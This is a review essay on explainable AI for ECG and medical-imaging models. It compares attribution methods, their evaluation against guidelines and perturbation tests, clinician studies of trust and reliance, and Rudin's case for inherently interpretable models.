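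Other studies have reported some of the same findings. The emergency-room abstract found that methods disagreed when applied to American data and a different network. Hutchinson and colleagues cite 2025 work by Patlatzoglou and colleagues as evidence that maps are unstable across models with the same architecture. The weakest point is probably the choice of settings, since SmoothGrad requires a noise level and Integrated Gradients requires a reference signal. A map can stop changing visibly without this showing that the choice was right, and Arends and colleagues admit that there is no objective rule for making it.

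Nor did they test newer architectures such as transformers, although Bhardwaj and colleagues ask for this and researchers already put Grad-CAM maps on them.

### Scoring maps against diagnostic guidelines

In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) asked whether heatmaps mark the regions that doctors should check under diagnostic guidelines. They deliberately did not examine whether the network used those regions.

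Gumpfer and colleagues trained four networks on the public PTB-XL dataset, one for each of four conditions, and two cardiologists defined where the evidence for each should be. They chose the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) for atrioventricular block, the ST segment for ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and the QRS complex for the two bundle branch blocks. Ayano's group had complained that no dataset marks the reasons for a diagnosis. Gumpfer's group worked around this by stretching every heartbeat to the same length, so that one set of marks could be used for thousands of recordings.

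They used only ECGs that the network had correctly identified as having the condition. For each of 13 methods, they added up the positive scores over all the beats and leads and calculated the share that fell in the right region, called coverage. A region that takes up more of the beat catches more by luck, so they corrected for chance:

$$\text{normalized coverage} = \frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{100 - C_{\text{random}}} \times 100$$

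For ischaemia, random scores had a coverage of 38.1%. A method called LRP-ε/SIGN reached 63.8%, so its normalized coverage is (63.8 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1) = 41.5%. Zero is chance, and a negative number means that the method tends to avoid the right region. These are some of the results:

| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
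| LRP-ε/SIGN | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient × Input | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.0 | −2.9 | 12.3 | 27.8 |
| Plain gradient | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| LRP-ε | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

LRP-ε, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, looks excellent for bundle branch blocks but terrible for ischaemia, where it put only 4.6% of its scores in the ST segment. This is because several popular methods multiply by the voltage or compare it with a reference, so they give high scores to tall waves, as Gradient × Input did in the earlier example. The scores of Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the size of the voltage. Such methods therefore do better when the evidence is in the tall QRS complex than when it is in the low, flat ST segment. The SIGN versions multiply by only the sign of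 the voltage (+1 or −1), which removes the advantage of tall waves.

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank each method by its worst result, reasoning that a hospital would choose one method and use it for every patient. The ranking changed little when they shifted the regions' edges slightly. When they widened the regions a lot, some of the poor methods rose above chance because the ST region now included part of the QRS complex.

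They left out faithfulness because an altered ECG is no longer realistic. The diagnosis depends on the shape of the waves, so the network's confidence may fall for reasons other than the missing evidence. This is a fair objection to perturbation tests, and it also applies to the Utrecht experiment. But it doesn't apply to randomizing the network's weights, which leaves the ECG unchanged, and they left that test out too. It would have been useful, because if LRP-ε/SIGN also marked the ST segment on an untrained network, its high coverage would be weak evidence of what the trained one had learned.

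They argue instead that every method explained the same network, so if one puts 63.8% of its scores in the ST segment and another puts 4.6% there, they can't both reflect what it relied on equally well. This is mostly right, although the methods measure different things, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. If the ischaemia network learned to use inverted T waves, a recognised sign of ischaemia outside the region the cardiologists marked, a faithful heatmap would score badly. The marks also apply to every lead, so a method gets full credit for highlighting the right moment in an uninformative lead.

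Gumpfer and colleagues say most of this themselves, and call their measure a complement to tests of faithfulness. But their claim that the SIGN methods are "a more suitable choice for clinical application" goes further than their evidence. They do show convincingly that several methods are biased towards tall waves. A reviewer could therefore treat an Integrated Gradients map that highlights the R wave as weak evidence that the network relied on it.

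### Colouring the ECG

Hutchinson and colleagues kept the methods the same and changed the input to test whether a network's explanations improve when its ECGs are easier to read. They trained two identical networks to detect a QT interval long enough to risk a dangerous heart rhythm. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. One network was trained on black-and-white pictures of single beats, and the other on the same pictures with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a published risk chart.

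The training data came from 22 healthy volunteers. On people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the colour network had an AUROC of 0.90 and the black-and-white one 0.72. As the authors acknowledge, this gap isn't surprising, because the labels came from the same chart as the colours, so the colour network could get the label almost directly from the colours.

Colour made the maps more stable for all eight methods and moved more of the scores into the QT region for seven of them. The shift into the QT region is also partly a result of the design, because the colour fills that region. Data from a second visit gave almost the same numbers, but the visit involved largely the same people, and only seven of them were at risk.

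Colour's apparent advantage in faithfulness disappeared when the team looked only at the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly, and for three methods it reversed. In the initial comparison, the median faithfulness score for occlusion maps had risen from −0.63 to 0.82 with colour.

The cause was the test, which measures how far the predicted risk falls when researchers alter the marked region. The black-and-white network had missed 102 of the 125 dangerous beats, and a predicted risk that is already near zero cannot fall much. Within the colour network, the faithfulness scores correlated with the predicted risk at between 0.91 and 0.96. Comparing two models' explanations by perturbation may therefore mostly measure which model is more confident. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only confident, correct predictions. It also does not affect the Utrecht result for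 Grad-CAM, because all the methods in that comparison explained the same networks.

### Why there is no agreed winner

In *Evaluating gradient based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2024) trained a network to measure intervals and wave heights, which gave them a better chance than most of knowing what the heatmaps should show. Medical experts judged the heatmaps from nine methods, and the researchers ran a perturbation test. The two evaluations disagreed considerably. No method was consistently best, although some were clearly worse than the rest, and the best choice depended on what the network was measuring.

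Even two versions of the perturbation test can rank models differently. An *insertion* test starts with a blank or blurred input and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so the prediction should rise quickly. A *deletion* test removes those parts first, so the prediction should fall quickly. *IECG* (2026) introduces a network trained to pay attention to abnormal regions, and reports that this network had the best insertion score of the models compared, but that some of the others did better on deletion.

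Comparisons of methods have accordingly produced a different favourite nearly every time:

| Comparison | What the network saw | Test | Best method | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suh and colleagues | Eight-second strips, one lead | Finding the premature beat, and perturbation | Grad-CAM | First |
| Arends and colleagues | One median beat, eight leads | Perturbation | SmoothGrad | Last |
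| Gumpfer and colleagues | Four-second extracts, 12 leads | Agreement with guidelines | LRP-ε/SIGN | Not tested |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Coloured picture of one beat | Perturbation | Occlusion | Last |

*Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* reports that Göttling and colleagues compared 13 methods and chose yet another, deep Taylor decomposition. The paper then used this method on a new set of networks.

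A reviewer therefore can't approve a heatmap just because its method did best in another study's comparison. The researchers would have to test it on their own model, and a few have started to. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, from June 2026, applies deletion, insertion and weight-randomization tests to its Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients maps. But its network receives only 261 milliseconds of signal after the peak of each R wave, which can cut off part of the T wave, going by the paper's figures for normal intervals. Testing the heatmaps wouldn't reveal the missing signal, because an attribution method can only mark what the network was given.

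## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

To find out whether explanations are useful, researchers have to study the people who use them. A heatmap could pass every perturbation test and still make no difference to a patient if the doctor has already seen the raised ST segment or has no time to look at the map. Only about a tenth of the heart studies that Salih's group counted consulted any experts.

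Studies of clinicians measure four different outcomes, which reviewers often merge:

- whether clinicians like the explanation, for instance because they find it clear or useful
- whether they trust the model more
- whether their decisions become more accurate
- whether they reject the model's advice when it is wrong

More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable. A doctor who trusted a model completely would accept all its wrong predictions, so an explanation that increases trust can do badly at helping doctors reject wrong predictions.

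Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. Four of the outcomes they tabulate roughly match the list above:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
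| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations had the best results on the outcome that matters least to patients, and very few studies measured the last outcome. Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Their ratings add up to 52 studies instead of 51, so they probably counted one twice. Their review excluded ECGs and other recordings over time, so the evidence on cardiology models has to come from individual studies.

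### What heart specialists say about explanations

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The saliency maps came from a model for detecting heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery. The clinicians first judged each ECG themselves, then saw its saliency map and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3.

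The clinicians found the maps slightly helpful (mean score 0.66) and slightly clinically relevant (0.96). Their confidence in the model's predictions averaged 1.71, so they evidently had other reasons to believe the predictions, perhaps from comparing them with their own reading of the ECG. The model and the clinicians were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.872 and 0.855.

The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues suspect the cause is how the network combines the 12 leads. If they are right, the maps could be faithful to the network and still unhelpful to a doctor. Because the clinicians assessed each ECG before seeing its map, the ratings can't show whether the maps would have improved a diagnosis.

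The 12 cardiologists surveyed by Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* were much more enthusiastic. The paper's system classifies heartbeats from 40 measurements, calculates SHAP values and uses a language model to turn the largest values into a short written report. Eleven cardiologists agreed that the reports increase trust in the model's predictions, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

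With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the result on trust runs from 61.5% to 99.8%. The main problem is that the cardiologists only gave opinions. They diagnosed nobody, so even a larger survey couldn't show whether the reports make doctors more accurate. The survey also had no comparison group that saw predictions without reports, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the SHAP values and how much from the predictions or the fluent text. The model was right in both of the example reports that Khalid and colleagues print. A cardiologist who learned to trust the model from reports like these might trust it just as much when it was wrong.

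Khalid and colleagues call the survey formative and say it isn't clinical validation. Elsewhere in the article, though, they write it demonstrated that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence".

Researchers sometimes narrow the evidence further by choosing cases in which the model is most certain, although doctors would need an explanation most when it is uncertain. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), two physicians assessed heatmaps from a model that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. For closer inspection, the researchers picked the heatmaps for the model's 15 most certain predictions.

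Interviews are better than ratings at showing what clinicians want. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 UK clinicians who read ECGs, including cardiologists, emergency doctors and general practitioners. Most did not mind whether they understood how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as the algorithm was highly accurate. An emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". A few did want to understand, either to know an algorithm's weaknesses or to be able to reassure patients.

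Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability strictly, as being able to understand every step the algorithm takes. The same clinicians liked pictures that showed which part of the ECG an algorithm had used, so they seem to have been rejecting only a full account of how the algorithm works. Their answer also assumed a level of accuracy that no developer can guarantee in every hospital. Most of them distrusted the ECG software they already had, which one called "wildly inaccurate".

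A trainee in anaesthesia said that highlighting part of an ECG "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". If so, highlighting will also make wrong conclusions more convincing.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that 79% of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. This is compatible with what the UK clinicians said, because doctors can trust a model more when they understand it and still be willing to use an accurate one they don't understand.

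In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals the same prediction explained in three ways. The prediction was the risk that a patient with heart failure would soon deteriorate, calculated from seven clinical measurements. Most participants preferred the SHAP explanation because its chart was intuitive, and they found the Anchors explanation too superficial.

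Participants also valued counterfactual explanations because they seemed to suggest actions a doctor could take, but Haas and colleagues warn against reading them as treatment advice. A counterfactual might show that the predicted risk would fall if one blood value were lower. This describes how the model's prediction would change, and a drug that lowered the value might do nothing for the patient's heart.

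Each participant saw only one patient's case and made no treatment decision. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which format these specialists like, but they did not test which one would help them catch a deteriorating patient. Haas and colleagues suggest showing a quick overview first, with more detail for those who want it.

### Does the explanation add anything to the prediction?

Doctors normally see an explanation together with a prediction, and a good prediction can make them more accurate by itself. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare doctors who see both with doctors who see only the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues also accepted comparisons with doctors who had no AI, so their count of 23 positive results out of 34 overstates how often explanations help.

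One of their own examples shows the problem. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three conditions:

| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The scan | 82.5% |
| The scan and the model's prediction | 87.7% |
| The scan, the prediction and a SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect on decisions. But as they acknowledge later in the review, the prediction accounts for 5.2 of those six percentage points, and the 0.8 that came with the map was not statistically significant. They also report that when the explanations led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

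In one breast cancer study, 28 clinicians used several versions of a decision aid, from a simple AI output to maps of the tumour's location and more detailed maps with confidence scores. Compared with the simplest version, the added detail lowered diagnostic accuracy and made the system harder to understand, while trust stayed about the same. Ud Din and colleagues rated the study as having a low risk of bias, so it deserves more weight than most of the studies in which explanations helped.

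Ud Din and colleagues found three studies in which radiologists read prostate MRI scans. In two, with 10 radiologists each, attribution maps did not help. Radiologists in one study rated the maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and those in the other found lesions no more accurately. In the third study, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. Ud Din and colleagues take this as support for their view that the kind of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That is plausible, but seven radiologists is a very small sample, and the studies also differed in other ways.

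Two studies of melanoma also used explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reported gains in dermatologists' trust and confidence. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) followed this with an eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, and reported a gain in accuracy. The accuracy result is more useful because trust and confidence can rise even when dermatologists make just as many mistakes.

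Results from experiments may not carry over to a busy hospital. When an emergency department gave 45 physicians a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during routine work, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. They ignored the predictions as well as the heatmaps, so the heatmaps may not be the reason the diagnoses stayed the same. Another study, in real clinics at three centres, did find that diagnoses improved.

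Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, looked beyond medicine. She reviewed 68 experiments and other user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which had a comparison without explanations. Their results varied widely:

| Effect of saliency maps | Studies that reported it | Share of the 47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Harm | 14 | 29.8% |

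The shares add up to more than 100% because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They therefore don't show that saliency maps help 55% of the time, and Müller warns against reading too much into them. Most participants were lay people, and only six studies used medical images. In the ones that compared saliency maps with no explanation, the maps usually didn't help medical experts.

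The participants' task mattered more than the choice of saliency map method. Saliency maps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in the model, such as reliance on an irrelevant image feature. They helped much less when people had to decide what an image showed, and only if the model was right. This suggests that saliency maps suit a developer checking an ECG model before release better than a cardiologist making a diagnosis.

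Müller also found that computed measures of an explanation's quality usually don't predict how well people perform with it. A method that ranked first in a perturbation test, as SmoothGrad did in Utrecht, might therefore help doctors no more than one that ranked last.

### Why the average can mislead

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, show how much clinicians differ in their response to the same explanations. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this three times, at least a day apart, first with only the images, then with the model's estimates as well, and finally with explanations too. The explanations highlighted parts of the image that resembled parts of images from the training data.

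| What the clinicians saw | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Images | 23.5 days |
| Images and estimates | 15.7 days |
| Images, estimates and explanations | 14.3 days |

The estimates clearly helped. The further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. Nicolson and colleagues tested the two stages as if they were separate groups of people, which can hide a small effect. But a paired test on the ten individual changes they publish gives a p-value of about 0.35, so their conclusion holds.

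That average combines six clinicians who improved with explanations and four who got worse. The two who improved most each reduced their error by 7.1 days, while the two who worsened most increased theirs by 4.4 and 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit. The only useful sign was the clinicians' own opinion afterwards, as those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be those who had improved.

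Self-reports are less trustworthy in some other studies than this suggests. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output. Even in Nicolson's study, the participant whose error rose most called it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded GA" (gestational age), which sounds like praise.

The explanations did not increase trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but the change was not significant. The clinicians nevertheless became slightly more confident in their own estimates. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear and relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could leave it unchanged or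 lower it.

Nicolson and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is how far the model's advice changes what a clinician does. They measured reliance partly with the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

A value of 0 means that the clinician ignored the model, and a value of 1 means that the clinician adopted its estimate. Whether this was wise depends on who was closer to the truth at the start. In these hypothetical cases, the fetus is 200 days old:

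| First estimate | Model's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 | 205 | 210 | 0.67 | Appropriate reliance, because the model was closer |
| 220 | 205 | 220 | 0 | Under-reliance, because the clinician ignored a better estimate |
| 203 | 215 | 210 | 0.58 | Over-reliance, because the clinician moved towards a worse one |

Ignoring a worse estimate also counts as appropriate. By this definition, the clinicians' reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

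The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. The model had such an advantage because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Because the model was so much more accurate, over-reliance was a minor danger in this experiment, but it is a much greater one with a model that makes serious mistakes.

### What happens when the model is wrong

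*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues in December 2023, describes a randomised trial that included deliberately biased models. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

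PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary on a patient safety website, reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the drop. On these figures, clinicians would become less accurate overall once biased predictions made up more than about 28% of the total, since 4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) = 0.28.

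The explanations revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trial suggests that busy doctors might see such a warning and follow the model anyway. This weakens one of the best arguments for faithful explanations, which is that they would help doctors notice when a model relies on something like electrical hum.

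Müller's finding that saliency maps help people detect faults seems to contradict this, but her participants were often judging the model, whereas Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing a patient. Someone looking for a fault may notice a highlighted bone that a doctor looking for pneumonia would pass over. Even in the fault-finding studies, the maps didn't lead participants to reject a biased model completely.

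Later research has mostly supported the trial's result. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe this experiment but left it out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, so improving the content of explanations may not protect patients.

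Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall than those using the same kind of system without them, but overruled the system's wrong outputs less often. A reviewer who recorded only the first result would call the heatmaps a success. Their safety would depend on how often the model was wrong and whether radiologists would have caught its mistakes without the heatmaps.

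Ud Din and colleagues report that 10 clinicians in one study complied with the AI 86% of the time, "even on deliberately misclassified cases", but elsewhere in the review they give 86% as the compliance rate across all the explanation formats. If that rate includes cases in which the model was right, it is much less alarming. Haas and colleagues describe what is probably the same study as using tables of clinical data. If so, it doesn't belong in a review of imaging.

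Two scoping reviews from 2026 cover a wider range of medical AI. One of them, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that wrong advice consistently made clinicians perform worse, and that they often couldn't tell it from good advice. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in unreliable ones, as they should, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

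These differences are hard to explain because researchers seldom measure enough outcomes in the same experiment. Only five studies in an earlier version of the review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. If accuracy falls and researchers haven't recorded when clinicians followed the model, the cause could be too much trust, too little trust or confusion.

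The other scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reports more positive findings. It lists 11 of 57 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but links three of them to over-reliance or similar biases. In one of those three, explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Clinicians can evidently improve on average and still rely too much on a model in some situations, such as when they are short of time or find an explanation very reassuring.

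The two positive safety results in Ud Din's table came from systems designed to make doctors think before agreeing with them. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the 10 clinicians who used it became more accurate and better at judging when to trust it. The other showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of marking the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both results are promising, but both studies had fewer than the 20 clinicians that Ud Din and colleagues require for a low risk of bias.

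Ud Din and colleagues favour example-based explanations partly because of these two studies. Their strongest evidence, though, is an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to LIME and another attribution method. The experiment measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and the participants were not medical experts, so it provides little evidence about whether such images would help a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis.

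Researchers could also test whether clinicians pay attention to what an explanation contains. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) kept a model's recommended insulin doses but shuffled the explanations, so that contributions were attributed to the wrong features. Clinicians then made decisions in 10 cases without knowing that the explanations were false. Researchers could do the same with ECGs by pairing correct predictions with heatmaps from other patients. If cardiologists were just as confident and accurate with the wrong heatmaps, the right ones could not be adding much.

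## Should a clinical model be interpretable in itself, or can an explanation be added afterwards?

If explanations seldom help doctors catch a model's mistakes, developers can either improve the explanations or stop building models that need them. Rudin (2018) argued for the second option in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The paper claims that a separate explanation can't match the model's behavior on every input, that a partly wrong explanation is unsafe when the stakes are high, and that an interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists. Most of Rudin's detailed examples come from criminal justice, so the third claim in particular needs testing on medical data.

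### Can an explanation match the model?

The first premise is nearly a matter of logic. If a simple formula gave the same output as a black box for every possible patient, a hospital could use the formula instead. So if the hospital still needs the black box, the formula must give a different output for some patients.

It also isn't enough for an explanation to match the model's outputs, because it can still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal record but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model doesn't use race.

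This argument works best against a simple model fitted to the whole black box. An explanation of a single prediction has to cover much less. Many neural networks are exactly linear within a small region around each input, so an exact formula can exist for one patient's ECG even if no short formula covers all patients. But for a ten-second ECG, that formula could have 60,000 coefficients. Although SHAP's scores add up to the prediction, they leave out how the features interact.

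Rudin also objects to explanations that are accurate but incomplete. In one of the paper's figures, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same. Both may accurately describe the network, but they don't explain why it labelled the photograph a husky. Researchers who show only the heatmap for the correct label hide this problem. ECG researchers could reveal it by printing the heatmap for atrial fibrillation next to the one for normal rhythm.

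### Is a partly wrong explanation dangerous?

An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and the user doesn't know in which cases. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust the explanation, and therefore that nobody can trust the black box either.

The last step of this argument goes too far, because a hospital can measure a model's accuracy on its own patients without any explanation. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which an AI model for ECGs reduced mortality. That result doesn't depend on whether heatmaps faithfully show how the model makes its predictions.

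Wrong explanations also matter less to a developer looking for faults, who can test each suspicion with an experiment. Rudin seems to accept this. A network that read chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment, and Rudin says that even an explained black box would have revealed the fault. Rudin's claim is probably too optimistic about busy doctors, given the results of Jabbour's trial, but it is reasonable for someone testing a model before release.

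The premise is stronger at the bedside. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz note that clinicians mostly use saliency maps as reassurance. If a map wrongly reassures a doctor who doubted a prediction, it removes a safeguard. An interpretable model doesn't fully solve this, since a doctor can also overlook a bad rule that is clearly shown.

Rudin has two more practical arguments. A doctor may know something that isn't in the data, and with a readable model the doctor can at least see that the model ignored it. Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data wrongly. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is

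$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

It would be 3% for the three questions in MOM's leukaemia tree. The argument hardly applies to ECG models, which get their data directly from a machine.

### Does an equally accurate interpretable model usually exist?

Rudin's evidence for the third premise comes mostly from data in which each variable already means something, such as age or number of previous arrests. A list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

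There is also a theoretical argument, based on what Rudin calls the *Rashomon set*. This is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the set of models under consideration, $L$ is a model's error, and $\varepsilon$ is how much extra error is acceptable. With limited data, many different models fit about equally well. The larger and more varied this group of well-fitting models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one.

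That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The set could contain thousands of neural networks and no short rule. When the set is large, a small change to the data can also produce a completely different model. Rudin thinks this gives experts more choice, but a doctor comparing MOM's leukaemia tree with ODT's might see it as a reason to trust neither.

Rudin's own recipe for building interpretable models accepts some loss of accuracy. It minimises

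$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a tree with five leaves and 20% errors scores 0.25, while one with 12 leaves and 15% errors scores 0.27. The recipe selects the smaller tree because its score is lower, even though it makes five more errors per 100 patients. The third premise therefore has to mean that the loss of accuracy is usually small, and someone has to measure that loss for each task.

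Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes a little further and doubts that such decisions ever need one. But Rudin also recognises that deep learning has major advantages for images, where individual pixels mean nothing. The same may be true of ECGs, because their voltages are more like pixels than like risk factors.

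### What interpretability costs in ECG models

Patlatzoglou and colleagues directly measured what is lost when a model is built to be interpretable. They started with a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the beat from them. Training encourages each number to control a separate aspect of the beat's shape, so a person can change one number and see how the waves change. Their best version used more than three million ECGs from Boston and Brazil. It described each beat with 80 numbers, and the rebuilt beats were typically off by only 0.006 mV.

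They then compared six models on three tasks: estimating a patient's age, identifying the patient's sex, and predicting death within five years. All the results come from test patients at the Boston hospital.

| Model | Input | Age, average error in years | Sex, AUC | Death, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network | Full ten seconds | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Deep network | Median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
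| Deep network | Rebuilt median beat | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | The 80 numbers | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear model | The 80 numbers | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | The 80 numbers | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Of these models, only the linear model and SCAN (symbol-concept association network) are interpretable. The linear model gives each number a weight. SCAN can estimate age from a heartbeat and also draw how the typical heartbeat changes with age.

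The linear model and SCAN were both much less accurate than the best deep network. The linear model's error on age was 2.5 years greater, and its AUC was 0.10 lower for sex and 0.11 lower for death. SCAN's error on age was 3.3 years greater, and its AUC was 0.13 lower for sex and 0.15 lower for death. Given one patient who died within five years and one who survived, the deep network would assign the higher risk to the patient who died 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the linear model and 72% for SCAN.

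Three simplifications lowered the linear model's performance on mortality. Using one beat instead of ten seconds lowered it by 0.03, because this discards changes from beat to beat. Compressing the beat lowered it by another 0.03, and replacing the small neural network with a linear formula lowered it by 0.05. More than half of the drop therefore came from simplifying the data, before the model itself became readable.

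Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having. The deep network trained on original beats did about 9% worse on beats rebuilt by the autoencoder, so it had evidently used fine details that the autoencoder discards. Patlatzoglou and colleagues say these details could be real signs of disease, or muscle activity and pacemaker spikes that happen to correlate with the answer. A network that relied on quirks of the Boston data would do well on Boston patients but might lose its advantage elsewhere.

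On the other hand, a model that a doctor could follow may lose more accuracy than the study found. Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven things at once, and the linear model has 80 weights, attached to features with no standard names. A shorter formula would probably be even less accurate. But the study tested only one family of interpretable models, so a better design might lose less.

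Patlatzoglou and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can provide clinical insight but make weaker predictions, and that explainability constraints "may always introduce a handicap on AI". They suggest that rigorous testing may be the better way to justify a model where accuracy matters most. They leave open whether an interpretable model could in principle predict as well.

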